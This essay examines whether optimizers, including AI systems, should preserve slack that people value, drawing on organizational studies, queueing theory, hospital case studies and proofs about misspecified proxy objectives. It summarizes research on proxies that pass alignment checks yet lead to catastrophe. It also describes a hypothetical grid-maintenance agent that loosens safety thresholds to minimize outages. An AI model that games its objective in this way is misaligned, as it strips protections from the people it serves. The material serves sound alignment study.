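# Should aligned AI optimizers deliberately preserve slack and inefficiency that people value?

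## What slack is and what people value in it

Slack is time, capacity, money or freedom of action that is not committed to a measured purpose. Examples include an empty hour in a clinic's appointment book, cash that a firm holds without a plan for it, and a worker's freedom to choose the order of tasks. Managers and economists have argued for decades about how much slack an organization should carry. The question now also applies to software that draws up rosters, assigns warehouse tasks and sends drivers to customers, because it works towards a written goal that seldom includes slack. Whether an AI system that serves people well should deliberately keep some slack, even if this lowers measured efficiency, depends first on what slack is and what people get out of it.

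The American sociologist Donald Roy described a good deal of slack in "Banana Time" (1959), his account of two months in a small group of factory workers operating clicking machines, presses that cut shapes out of sheet material with a die. In *Time and job satisfaction*, a reprint of the study, Roy (1990) described very simple operations repeated over an extra-long day, six days a week, and a "beast of monotony" that the group had to fight. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast about classic works on management, the group was fairly isolated from the rest of the factory and supervisors seldom came by. Roy got through the early days by inventing private games, setting himself arbitrary targets and varying the tasks where he could, and then began to notice what the others were doing.

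The operators' day had named interruptions. At peach time, an operator called Sammy shared out fruit. Banana time followed about an hour later. Every day, his workmate Ike took the single banana from Sammy's lunch box and ate it, over Sammy's protests. Window time, pickup time, fish time and coke time broke up the remaining hours. Some of this was needling, and little of it was restful in the ordinary sense, but Roy credited these rituals with making the job bearable.

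A scheduler that counts output would not record any of this. Its data would show presses standing still for a few minutes at about the same times each day, which would look like waste that could easily be cut by staggering the breaks or moving Ike to another room. Tracking today is much finer than anything Roy's foremen had. In the warehouses that *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes, a labor-tracking system marks "time off task" once two or three minutes pass without recorded work. Workers fit a snack or a trip to the bathroom inside that window, and if a snack takes a minute too long, the system records it against them.

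### Three definitions

In mathematical optimization, slack is the amount of a limited resource that a solution leaves unused. An optimization problem asks for the choice x that scores highest on some objective while respecting limits. A typical limit has the form a·x ≤ b, where a·x is the amount of a resource used and b is the amount available. Mathematicians add a slack variable s, which cannot be negative, to turn the inequality into the equation a·x + s = b. When s is zero, the constraint binds, meaning that the resource has run out and the limit prevents a higher score.

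In an invented workshop, four operators work ten-hour days, which gives 2,400 minutes of labor a day, and each piece takes two minutes. If customers have ordered 1,000 pieces, the best plan uses 2,000 minutes and s is 400, so an extra minute would add nothing to output. If they have ordered 1,500, the best plan uses every minute to make 1,200 pieces, s is zero, and an extra minute would add half a piece. Textbooks call this general property of such problems complementary slackness: at the best solution, either a resource has no slack or having more of it would not improve the result. If the fruit rituals take 100 minutes a day in all, they don't reduce output in the slow season, but they reduce it by 50 pieces in the busy season. The calculation gives the rituals no value of their own in either season, because leftover time adds nothing to the objective.

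Richard Cyert and James March introduced the idea of slack to the study of organizations in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which treats a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. In *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, Suzuki (2013) quotes their definition of organizational slack as the gap between the resources a firm has and the payments it must make to hold that coalition together. Even very successful firms keep some slack, although in conventional economic theory the gap is zero in equilibrium. Later writers separated absorbed slack, which is already built into operations as spare machines, surplus stock or extra support staff, from unabsorbed slack such as cash, which managers can redeploy at will.

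*Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* defines slack as the excess of resources allocated over the minimum needed for the assigned tasks, which is close to the mathematical definition, b minus a·x. The paper ties the existence of slack to asymmetric information within the firm. A division knows roughly how little it could manage with, while head office has to guess. On that account, some slack survives only because head office can't measure the minimum, and better measurement would shrink it even if nobody had decided to remove it.

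Zvi Mowshowitz's essay "Slack" (2017) considers a person instead of a firm and defines slack as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior". His examples include margin for error, the chance to wait for a better offer, and the ability to do the right thing when it is expensive. *another look at slack*, a later essay that defends the definition, distinguishes slack from freedom using the old quip that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law removes an option from both, but it binds only the poor, since the rich were going to sleep at home anyway. Slack in this sense depends on how a person's constraints interact rather than on their number, so one tight constraint can leave someone with less slack than a dozen loose ones would.

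The essay lists three ways to escape a binding constraint: someone lifts it, the person acquires a buffer of resources against it, or the person finds options that avoid it. It adds that lifting a constraint can reduce slack if everyone then has to spend what they gained to compete. Mobile phones, for example, let people leave the house while waiting for a call, but employers and friends soon expected an answer at any hour.

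All three definitions compare what is available with what some requirement takes up. They differ in whose requirement it is, so they can classify the same minute differently. A warehouse worker waiting for her next item is idle, and the scheduler's slack variable is positive at that moment. But if she may not leave the station, has no chair and does not know whether the wait will last ten seconds or ten minutes, she has very little slack in Mowshowitz's sense. Ike and Sammy had the opposite arrangement. Their working day was full on paper, but it reliably included a few minutes that belonged to them.

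### What people use it for

Engineers and operations managers mostly think of slack as a buffer that absorbs variation in demand, supply or effort. When utilization, the share of capacity in use, is close to 100 percent, somebody has to wait whenever orders bunch together, a machine jams or a worker falls ill. Cyert and March, as Suzuki reports, argued that financial slack absorbs surplus in good years, which keeps expectations from rising too fast, and supplies emergency resources in bad years so that the firm can still meet those expectations.

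Slack also makes room for experiments. Cyert and March argued that it lets a firm fund new ideas that one department badly wants but a tight budget would rule out, because rival managers scrutinize an uncertain project less harshly when nothing else has a claim on the money. Later researchers distinguished problemistic search, in which a firm looks for a solution to a known shortfall, from slack search, in which people try things because they have resources to spare. Nohria and Gulati (1997) describe a dispute over whether slack helps innovation. Opponents hold that it weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful research spending, while defenders hold that it lets people try projects that may turn out to be important. The evidence from firms is mixed.

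Slack also gives people discretion, including the freedom to rest. In *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, the sociologist Erhard Friedberg reads Cyert and March this way. In his reading, organizational slack consists of partly hidden reserves that let people escape the constraints management puts on them, and it is both the source and the result of the leeway they try to protect. Roy's private games at the press are one example. Another is in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, where workers take short pauses by opening a menu screen on their monitors, because they have noticed that time spent there does not lower their rate. More discretion is not always better for everyone, since some people drift without pressure and prefer a full timetable, but choosing such a timetable is still different from having a system impose it.

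Last, people use slack to be with one another. Banana time is the clearest case. It needed several people with a shared history of jokes to be free in the same room at the same moment. A scheduler could give Sammy and Ike as much free time as before, but at different hours, and the ritual would end even though the total hadn't changed. This is probably the hardest of the four uses to write into an objective, because it depends on when several people are free together, which can't be determined from one person's hours.

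### Waste and friction

Much of the disagreement over slack is about whether to call it waste. Economists who work on agency theory, which studies how managers act when owners cannot fully watch them, tend to call it that. Their examples, as Suzuki summarizes them, are pleasant offices, excess pay, and acquisitions that please the manager but do nothing for shareholders. Their objection has force because resources that aren't measured can't be audited, and a manager who says a budget is for exploration may be spending it on something else. But a pleasant office is waste only from the shareholders' point of view, since the person who works in it values it. Unused capacity is waste without qualification when nobody affected would miss it, as with a machine that heats an empty room. In every other case, calling it waste involves a judgment about whose wants count.

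Friction is the effort or delay that a task requires, such as changing the die on a press or walking to fetch material. It takes up time that could be slack, although a casual observer may confuse the two because the machine produces nothing during either. One warehouse worker in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* described sitting on boxes for a moment's rest because the workstations had no chairs and the breakroom was far away. That rest is slack, and the long walk to the breakroom is friction. Moving the breakroom closer would remove friction and leave the workers better off, provided that they kept the saved time and were not given a higher target.

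### Proxies and Goodhart's law

An optimizer is a system, from a simple rostering program to a very capable AI model, that searches for the actions that score highest on a stated objective. The objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want that leaves part of it out. Pieces per hour, for example, is a proxy for a well-run workshop. A system is aligned when it acts on what the people it serves want, including what they did not state. This definition leaves open who those people are. In Roy's factory, the owner and the operators would have valued banana time differently, and a system aligned with the owner alone might have abolished it and still met the definition.

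Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure pursued as a target stops tracking what it measured. When nobody is trying to raise pieces per hour, a high figure usually indicates skilled people, sound machines and a tolerable day. Once an optimizer ranks thousands of possible schedules by that figure, the top schedules include some that raise it by means such as shortening breaks and separating friends. The figure tracked the workshop's other merits among ordinary schedules, but the optimizer has searched beyond those. In one class of cases, the goods left out of the measure provably fall as low as they can go.

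People also change their behavior when they are measured, which makes the proxy less reliable. When warehouse workers learn which screen stops the clock, the recorded rate partly reflects who knows the trick. If the warehouse closes the loophole, its number becomes more accurate, but the workers lose a pause that nobody had weighed against that gain.

### Two distinctions

Some slack serves the stated goal. A workshop that wants to make the most pieces over a year, and that models illness and breakdowns properly, will keep spare operators because it makes more pieces with them. An optimizer that cuts this reserve is making a mistake by its own standard, which better forecasts or a longer horizon would correct. People value other slack for reasons outside the goal, and better forecasts will not protect it.

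Banana time could be valued for its benefits to the firm or for its own sake. Roy's abstract recommended the study to readers concerned with job satisfaction and morale, and a manager might keep the ritual because contented operators quit less often. One way to tell the two kinds of value apart is to imagine a substitute. Suppose a small bonus reduced quitting by the same amount with less lost output. An optimizer that had kept banana time to retain workers would now be right, by its own objective, to drop it. Sammy and Ike might or might not take the bonus, but they would feel that the exchange lost them something. Arguing that slack is worth the lost output therefore protects it less than it seems to, because the argument holds only until something else provides the same benefit more efficiently.

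The other distinction is between slack left to people and slack in the optimizer itself, meaning how hard it optimizes. A system can stop at a result that is good enough, or it can be a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. A gentler optimizer will often leave people more room, but it doesn't have to. Suppose that in the workshop's busy season, when the maximum is 1,200 pieces, the scheduler only has to reach 95 percent of that. Making 1,140 pieces takes 2,280 minutes and frees 120. Those minutes could become shared breaks, but they could also go to running the presses slowly or to sending one operator home two hours early without pay. All of these schedules meet the target, so what the operators get depends on the rule for choosing among them.

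The reverse combination is also possible. A scheduler instructed to maximize output, but required to preserve at least 30 shared minutes a day, would keep the operators' fruit breaks and optimize everything else as far as it could, including the pace of work between breaks.

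## How an optimizer removes what its objective leaves out

A scheduler that must preserve 30 shared minutes and otherwise maximizes output gains nothing by leaving a 31st. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. It models a person who wants several things and a machine whose objective includes only some of them, and identifies conditions under which the machine's progress on its objective makes the person worse off.

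### The model

The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that the person cares about. The model rests on these assumptions:

- A cost function C determines what is feasible. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute, so more of any good uses up something that the other goods need.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, below which it cannot fall.
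- The person's utility U is continuous and also rises strictly with every attribute.
- The person can change the world only through the machine, by giving it a proxy utility function. The proxy depends on J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them.
- The machine moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states. Proxy utility eventually approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.
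- The proxy never changes, and nothing else connects the machine's behavior to the person's utility.

The first theorem is that when a machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. Suppose that slack is missing from the proxy and that the final state still contains more than the minimum. Reducing slack slightly would leave proxy utility unchanged and free resources that the machine could use to raise an attribute the proxy does include. The new state would score higher, so the supposed final state was not the best one. The argument doesn't depend on how much people value slack, so the result holds even if they value it a great deal.

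This does not yet show that anyone is worse off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem deals with harm and requires compactness, which means that for every utility level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or undesirable. Given compactness, for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it omits and any utility level, however low, optimization will eventually bring utility down to that level if the attribute's lower bound is low enough. Without compactness, the result fails for some incomplete proxy.

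Compactness usually holds because of diminishing returns. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained, per unit of cost, from a small increase in that attribute. Suppose utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and marginal costs stay above some positive number. Then compactness follows if every sensitivity shrinks toward zero as its attribute grows. Trading one good for another may be worthwhile at first, but the machine keeps doing it long after it stops being worthwhile.

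The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four amounts. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality alone, and the other two attributes can fall to zero. The proxy is then highest with about 7.1 of each attribute it includes and none of the others, for a utility of 14.1. A feed that began with 2 of each included attribute and 6 of each omitted one had a utility of 16, so the optimizer has made it worse. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, utility rose for a while, leveled off and then fell, ending below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy included.

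### A 480-minute shift

An invented eight-hour shift has the same structure with only two attributes, w minutes of work and s minutes of slack, which together cannot exceed 480. Its true value is V = ln(w) + 0.25 ln(s). The natural logarithms express diminishing returns, and the weight of 0.25 makes a 1 percent increase in slack worth a quarter as much as a 1 percent increase in work. At the best split, moving a minute from one use to the other gains nothing, so 1/w equals 0.25/s. Slack is therefore a quarter of work, which gives 384 minutes of work and 96 minutes of slack.

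| Slack (minutes) | Work (minutes) | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 280 | 6.96 |
| 96 | 384 | 7.09 |
| 30 | 450 | 6.96 |
| 5 | 475 | 6.57 |
| 1 | 479 | 6.17 |

A proxy that counts only w is higher in each row than in the row above, so an optimizer pushes slack toward zero, or toward whatever minimum the circumstances impose. As slack falls from 96 minutes to 5, the proxy rises by 24 percent and V falls by 0.53. With slack held at 96 minutes, work would have to fall from 384 minutes to 227 to lower V by the same amount. With 5 minutes of slack left, another minute of slack would be worth about 24 times as much as another minute of work, but the proxy counts only the work.

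The top of the table shows how a proxy's track record can mislead. If the shift starts with 200 minutes of slack, roughly the first hundred minutes of cuts raise both the proxy and V, so a manager who tested the proxy over that range would conclude that it works well. Further cuts lower V, which returns to its original value at about 30 minutes of slack.

The harm in this example depends on the shape of V. If true value were w + 0.25s, with no diminishing returns, the best amount of slack would be zero, and maximizing the proxy would give the correct answer. Leaving slack out of the objective explains why an optimizer removes it, but showing that the removal does harm also requires showing that the early minutes of slack are worth much more than the later ones. That is easy to believe of a trip to the bathroom but less obvious of a third coffee break.

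### Objections to the model

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) asks when maximizing a proxy does harm, and he finds compactness both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the second theorem guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough, and in practice it may not be. In his example, happiness x and beauty y are equally valuable and subject to the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness drives beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that began with 3 of each but a slight gain for one that began with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only one of them ends in harm.

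This criticism also applies to slack. Suppose labor law guarantees 40 minutes of breaks in the 480-minute shift. The optimizer cuts slack to 40 minutes and stops there, at a value of 7.01. That is an improvement for a workplace that started with 200 minutes of slack, but a loss for one that started with 96. An optimizer with an incomplete objective can therefore help a workplace that has far too much slack, but a manager cannot tell from the theorem alone which kind of workplace theirs is.

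Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function that has a worst possible value. Neth points out that proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The logarithm in the shift example has the same problem, since V falls without limit as slack approaches zero, and no real shift is infinitely bad. But this barely affects the result. If ln(1 + s) replaces ln(s), a shift with no slack has a finite value of 6.17, the best amount of slack is still about 95 minutes, and the proxy still drives slack to zero.

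Neth offers two conditions in place of compactness. Minimal Balance requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility contain more than the minimum of some omitted good. If it holds, maximizing the proxy never gives the best result. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some omitted good be above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that good at its minimum be worse than today. If it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have. With the 40-minute legal break, Minimal Balance holds for the shift whatever its starting point, while Actual Balance holds if the shift starts at 96 minutes and fails if it starts at 200. These conditions are more useful than compactness for judging a real workplace, because people can debate them using what they know about its present state.

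All these results describe where optimization ends up, and Neth stresses that they don't show how long it takes to get there. A machine searching an enormous space of strategies may take a long time. There is less reason for comfort in the case of the shift, because its objective has one variable and an ordinary scheduling program finds the extreme immediately.

Another objection is that some goods increase together. In the model, C rises strictly with every attribute, so giving up slack always makes room for more of something else. But a tired operator may produce less in 475 minutes of work than in 440. Suppose rest improves the work, so that recorded output is w × s^0.1, and this effect accounts for 0.1 of slack's weight of 0.25 in V. The remaining 0.15 reflects the value people place on slack for its own sake. An optimizer that counts only output now keeps about 44 minutes of slack, at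 a value of 7.02. Up to that point more slack means more output, and beyond it the two compete as the model assumes.

The objection therefore weakens the conclusion a good deal, since the loss is now 0.07, whereas before it was 0.53 at 5 minutes and still growing. But it doesn't refute the conclusion, because the optimizer keeps only the slack that raises total output, and keeps even that only if its objective measures output over a long enough period to register fatigue.

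### Proxies that pass a test

Neth also notes that the model covers only what he calls subset proxies, which ignore some attributes altogether. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues consider other kinds of error in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). In their scenario, researchers train an agent, check that its values are close to human values by some standard, and then release it to optimize the world. They ask whether a disastrous set of values can pass the check.

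They define an optimizer as a rule with three inputs: an amount of optimizing power k, a target function that scores states of the world, and a starting probability distribution over those states. The rule outputs a new distribution. When k is zero, the distribution doesn't change, and as k grows, the expected score never falls. As k grows without limit, the probability of a score above any level below the maximum approaches one, and the expected score approaches the maximum. These last two requirements are equivalent when scores are bounded. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the probability of each state by e raised to the power of k times its score, then rescales the results to sum to one.

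The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if the expected human value of the outcome falls to its lowest possible level as k grows, for every optimizer and every starting distribution. In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, N, and both humans and the agent score each state from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best outcome imaginable. The check allows the two sets of scores to differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 shows that if humans rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is at least 1/N, that is, whenever the check tolerates even one error. The proof copies the human scores and changes only the worst state's score, raising it to 1.

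The paper illustrates this with two trains approaching a junction. Humans rate letting both go straight at 0.9, the two ways of diverting one train at 0.7 and 0.4, and diverting both, which causes a crash, at 0. A catastrophic proxy has the same values for the first three options but 1.0 for the crash. If a Boltzmann optimizer starts with the four states equally likely, the probability of a crash is 70 percent when k is 10 and over 99 percent when k is 50. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, and the check would have to rule out an error on any of them.

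Theorem 4.2 covers the case where humans rate some states as perfect and use at least three different scores. If P states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass only when β is at least (P + 1)/N. With 1,000 possible timetables and a check that tolerates 10 errors, one error is enough for catastrophe if no timetable is perfect. If 50 are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to mark down all 50, because some optimizer could settle on any that kept the top score. It also has to promote the worst timetable, which brings the total to 51 errors and fails the check. Error is more tolerable when people would be fully content with many outcomes, because most of the outcomes an optimizer might settle on are then good.

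For slack, this suggests that it helps if staff would be equally happy with any timetable that includes a decent break. But a proxy could score the 50 perfect timetables correctly and make only one error, giving the worst timetable a score of 1. It would pass the check and would not count as catastrophic under the definition, yet an optimizer that breaks ties badly could still choose the worst timetable.

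Both theorems concern which proxies can pass the check, and Cross and colleagues are clear that neither estimates how often training produces such proxies. In another version of the model, where states vary continuously, they prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass however strict the check is. The proof adds a narrow spike at the worst point of the human value function, which they concede is not a natural construction. Calculating a probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model lacks.

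An optimizer can remove slack without any such unlucky spike if its objective leaves slack out. Under the assumptions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, optimizing any proxy that covers only some of what people value, and omits slack, drives slack to its minimum once the optimizer settles. How often designers write such objectives is uncertain, though real systems such as Amazon's staffing software provide some evidence.

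### Listing every good with the wrong weights

Adding slack to the objective may not be enough. Cross and colleagues also study tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute humans care about but may trade those attributes off at different rates than humans would. Their Theorem 6.1 shows that when the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, any combination in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the unique maximum of some tradeoff proxy. If humans value one of these combinations very little, an agent can still end up there even though its objective includes everything they care about. In their example, a restaurant agent's objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but some objectives of this kind would lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

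In the 480-minute shift, every way of dividing the full time between work and slack is such a combination, so the wrong weights can produce any of them, including a shift that is nearly all slack. If the proxy is ln(w) + a ln(s), the optimizer chooses 480a/(1 + a) minutes of slack. Halving the correct weight, from 0.25 to 0.125, gives 53 minutes of slack and a true value of 7.05. Doubling it to 0.5 gives 160 minutes and 7.04. Slack falls to about 5 minutes only when the weight is as low as 0.01, which gives a true value of 6.55. Moderate errors reduce the true value only slightly here because V is fairly flat around its peak. A designer who makes a rough guess at the weight therefore does far better than one who leaves slack out, although both would be at some risk under the theorem.

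### When the objective is complete

Completeness therefore requires the right attributes and roughly the right exchange rates between them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much a designer would have to specify. Under the paper's conditions, any objective that keeps a highly capable agent safe must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. Here p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. D measures divergence and grows as the results of optimizing an arbitrary objective get worse. Intuitively, any single acceptable outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to cover roughly 1/p of them, or a million outcomes if p is one in a million.

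The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the groups remain independent. Slack in a timetable is much easier to describe than such values, since a shift with 95 minutes of slack is nearly as good as one with 96, and a formula with one weight conveys most of what matters. The result bears more on agents with open-ended tasks. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and whose proxy objective is to minimize outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. This removes a buffer that the designers did not think to list and makes a large blackout more likely.

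They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information improves on the starting point when combined with a limited amount of optimization pressure. The shift that began with 200 minutes of slack behaves this way if the optimizer stops near 96. Quantilizers are one proposal for limiting the pressure.

A trained system may not follow the objective it was given, even if that objective is complete. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide the gap into three errors: the model cannot represent the ideal behavior exactly, it learns from limited data, and training stops short of the best fit. They argue that none of the three is ever zero in practice. For a scheduler trained on V, small errors would do little harm, for the same reason that a rough weight does little harm. Larger errors are likely in conditions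 that differ from the training data, such as an unusually busy season. A program that directly calculates the maximum of V avoids the problem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept the usual assumption that better optimization produces more value when the objective is complete and the system follows it. An optimizer that maximizes V keeps 96 minutes of slack without being told to protect it, and that is the right amount by the standard of whoever holds the values V represents. If the shift shrinks to 400 minutes, it keeps 80, because the best share is still a fifth. Requiring at least 60 minutes of slack in the full shift would change nothing, and requiring at least 120 would lower V slightly, from 7.092 to 7.083.

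## What spare capacity does in organizations

An optimizer also keeps slack that nobody values for its own sake if doing so raises its score. Buffers are the clearest example, and queueing theory shows how large they need to be.

### Waiting times and utilization

Suppose a pharmacist serves customers one at a time, in order of arrival. Each takes five minutes on average, though some take much longer, and they turn up at random. Her utilization, u, is the share of her time that she spends serving. Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a set of lecture notes from the Israeli technical university, derives the average wait from what a new customer finds on arrival. Let S be the average service time, λ the average number of arrivals per minute and W the average wait, so that u = λS. The new customer has to wait for:

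- Everyone already in line. Little's law, a general result about queues, puts their average number at λW. Serving them takes λW × S, or uW.
- The person at the counter, if there is one, which has a probability of u. Suppose that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which the time already spent on a customer gives no clue to the time remaining. The remainder then averages S, which adds uS to the expected wait.

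Together these give W = uW + uS, and therefore W/S = u/(1 − u).

| Utilization | Average wait, in service times | Average wait at five minutes per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 95 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 8 hours 15 minutes |

A pharmacist who is busy 95 percent of the time serves about 6 percent more customers than one who is busy 90 percent of the time, but her customers wait more than twice as long. She can't save idle minutes for the next rush, and the closer she works to full capacity, the longer each rush takes to clear. Waits also vary widely. At 90 percent, one customer in ten doesn't wait at all, while about one in eight waits more than 100 minutes. Kingman (1962) proved in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic* that, under certain conditions, waits in other single-server queues approach the same long-tailed pattern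 as utilization nears 100 percent.

The table assumes a particular amount of randomness. Kingman's formula, which bears the same mathematician's name, allows for more or less of it:

W/S ≈ u/(1 − u) × (Ca² + Cs²)/2

Here Ca is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and Cs is the same ratio for service times. Both equal 1 in the pharmacist's case, which gives the values in the table. If customers arrived exactly on schedule and each took exactly five minutes, both ratios would be zero, and she could work almost without a pause while nobody waited. Predictability can therefore replace slack. If better scheduling halves the variability term, utilization can rise from 80 to 89 percent while the average wait stays at four service times.

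The share of idle time an organization needs also depends on its size. When ten pharmacists share one line and each is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is about two thirds of a service time, compared with nine service times for an equally busy pharmacist working alone. A large operation, such as a fleet whose idle drivers serve as its buffer, can therefore manage with a smaller share of idle time, though how much smaller depends on the work. *How many operating rooms are needed to manage non-elective surgical cases?* simulated 3 to 12 rooms and found that waits climbed steeply once utilization reached 70 to 75 percent.

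### An unscheduled operating room

St. John's Regional Health Center in Springfield, Missouri, had almost no free operating-room time in 2002. Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir made its case famous in *Scarcity* (2013), a book about how shortages of time and money affect decisions. According to a retelling of the book's account by DayBack, a scheduling-software company, the hospital performed 30,000 operations a year in 32 fully booked rooms. About 20 percent were unplanned, and staff sometimes operated at two in the morning. Nobody could predict a particular emergency, but the overall number was quite regular. Twenty percent of 30,000 is about 16 a day, and if emergencies arrive independently of one another, a hospital can expect at least eight on nearly every day of the year.

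*Creating a Collaborative Model to Improve Patient Flow* (Dempsey, 2008) is a first-hand account by the hospital's vice-president for surgical and emergency services, who led the change it describes. Surgeons held blocks of operating-room time, which the hospital reallocated every four months according to utilization. This rule was a simple optimizer with utilization as its proxy. A block with room left for emergencies would have looked badly used. Blocks took up close to 100 percent of the schedule, so emergency patients either displaced people with appointments or waited until the blocks ended at about five in the afternoon.

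Eugene Litvak, a professor of operations management, urged the hospital to separate scheduled from unscheduled operations. A group of trauma surgeons agreed to give up their block of time in one operating room for a 30-day trial, and from November 2002 nobody could book that room before 6 a.m. on the day of surgery. Surgeons sorted the unscheduled cases into four classes, from those that needed the next available room to those that could wait up to 24 hours, and the head of surgery penalized anyone who misclassified a case. The hospital aimed to keep the room no more than 60 percent full.

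Dempsey reports that surgery between 7 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. grew by 5.1 percent and that the need for operating rooms after 3 p.m. fell by 45 percent. Overtime fell from almost 6 percent to 2.3 percent. The trauma surgeons earned 4.5 percent more because they could rely on their remaining blocks. Over five years, the hospital's surgical volume rose by 33 percent.

The story has become popular with advocates of slack, but it calls for some caution. By the time Dempsey published these figures, she worked for PatientFlow Technology, a company that had a stake in such projects. She compares the hospital only with its own past, and much else changed over the five years. DayBack puts the gain in overall volume at 7 to 11 percent, which matches neither of Dempsey's volume figures.

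The hospital also spread planned surgery more evenly over the week. An Arm and a Leg (2025), a podcast about the cost of health care, explains Litvak's reasoning that crowding on the wards comes mainly from scheduled surgeries that bunch on certain days, and much less from random emergencies. Administrators who thought they had to build enough capacity for the peaks could reduce the peaks instead. Dempsey reports that smoothing admissions at St. John's created 59 percent more inpatient capacity without adding beds. In terms of Kingman's formula, the hospital used a buffer to absorb the variation it could not control, then reduced the variation it was causing.

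Other hospitals report similar results, also from before-and-after comparisons. At the referral center in *Re-engineering the operating room using variability methodology to improve health care value* (2013), managers separated the two streams and allocated blocks on the basis of 80 percent use. Over the next 12 months, surgical volume rose by 4 percent and net operating income by 38 percent, while overtime fell by 27 percent. Daytime utilization rose by 5 percent because same-day changes to the schedule fell by 70 percent. In *Impact of changed management policies on operating room efficiency*, a hospital reserved three of its 17 rooms for unplanned cases. It then performed 4.3 percent more planned operations in the remaining 14, with 26 percent less overtime, and the number of nights without surgery rose from 55 to 112.

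In a better-controlled study, *Dedicated operating room for emergency surgery generates more utilization, less overtime*, van Veen-Berkx, Elkhuizen and colleagues (2015) examined where hospitals should keep spare surgical capacity. Earlier simulations had favored closing the dedicated emergency operating room and leaving a little free time in every other room, so that an emergency patient gets the first one to fall vacant. The researchers tested this with 467,522 operations at three university medical centers, one of which had closed its dedicated room. Utilization there rose slightly, but so did overtime. The two centers that kept a dedicated room had a larger rise in utilization, less overtime and proportionally fewer cancellations caused by emergencies. One plausible reason is that each department gains by filling its own free time and relying on everyone else's, which a simulation that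 holds the reserve fixed would not capture.

### When an optimizer keeps the buffer

Some of this slack needs no protection from an optimizer that understands queues. Suppose that each customer the pharmacist serves is worth v, and that having one person wait for the length of one service time costs c. In that length of time she serves u customers on average, while u²/(1 − u) people stand in line. The net value is

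vu − c × u²/(1 − u),

which is highest when u = 1 − 1/√(1 + v/c). If v is 24 times c, the best utilization is 80 percent. An optimizer with this objective leaves the pharmacist idle for a fifth of the day, although the objective gives idleness no value at all.

The result depends on who bears the burden of waiting. If most of it falls on customers, and the pharmacy's objective includes only a quarter of it, the optimizer raises utilization to about 90 percent and the average wait from four service times to nearly nine. *Simulation-based evaluation of operating room management policies* simulates a hospital that closes its dedicated emergency operating room. The closure cut idle time at the end of the day from about 28 minutes per room to 24. Patients with appointments waited two or three minutes longer, while the wait for emergency patients rose from 4.5 minutes to 22.7. The hospital also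 treated about eight fewer cases a week. A system that minimized idle time would therefore have closed the room despite the longer emergency waits, whereas one that maximized the number of operations would have kept it.

An optimizer with the right objective can also have an inaccurate model of the world. If the pharmacy's records come from an unusually steady period and understate the variability term by half, the optimizer chooses a utilization of 86 percent. It predicts an average wait of three service times, but customers wait an average of six.

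The value of a reserve against rare shocks is harder to estimate, because most records contain no such shocks. Suppose a reserve costs $50,000 a year and prevents a $1 million loss in an emergency that has a 10 percent chance of occurring each year. The reserve is worth twice its price. But there is a 73 percent chance that three years of records will contain no such emergency, in which case a system that relies on those records alone will find no benefit from the reserve. People who remember the last emergency, or who have read about one elsewhere, have evidence that those records lack.

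Planners can reserve capacity before they need it, and *Operating-Room scheduling under uncertainty* surveys several methods for doing so in surgery. Stochastic optimization finds the schedule that performs best on average across many possible days, while robust optimization finds one that still works on the worst days in a specified set. Both methods will keep time free for emergencies even if planners assign no value to free time itself, but they don't account for events that planners left out of their scenarios.

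### Slack and innovation

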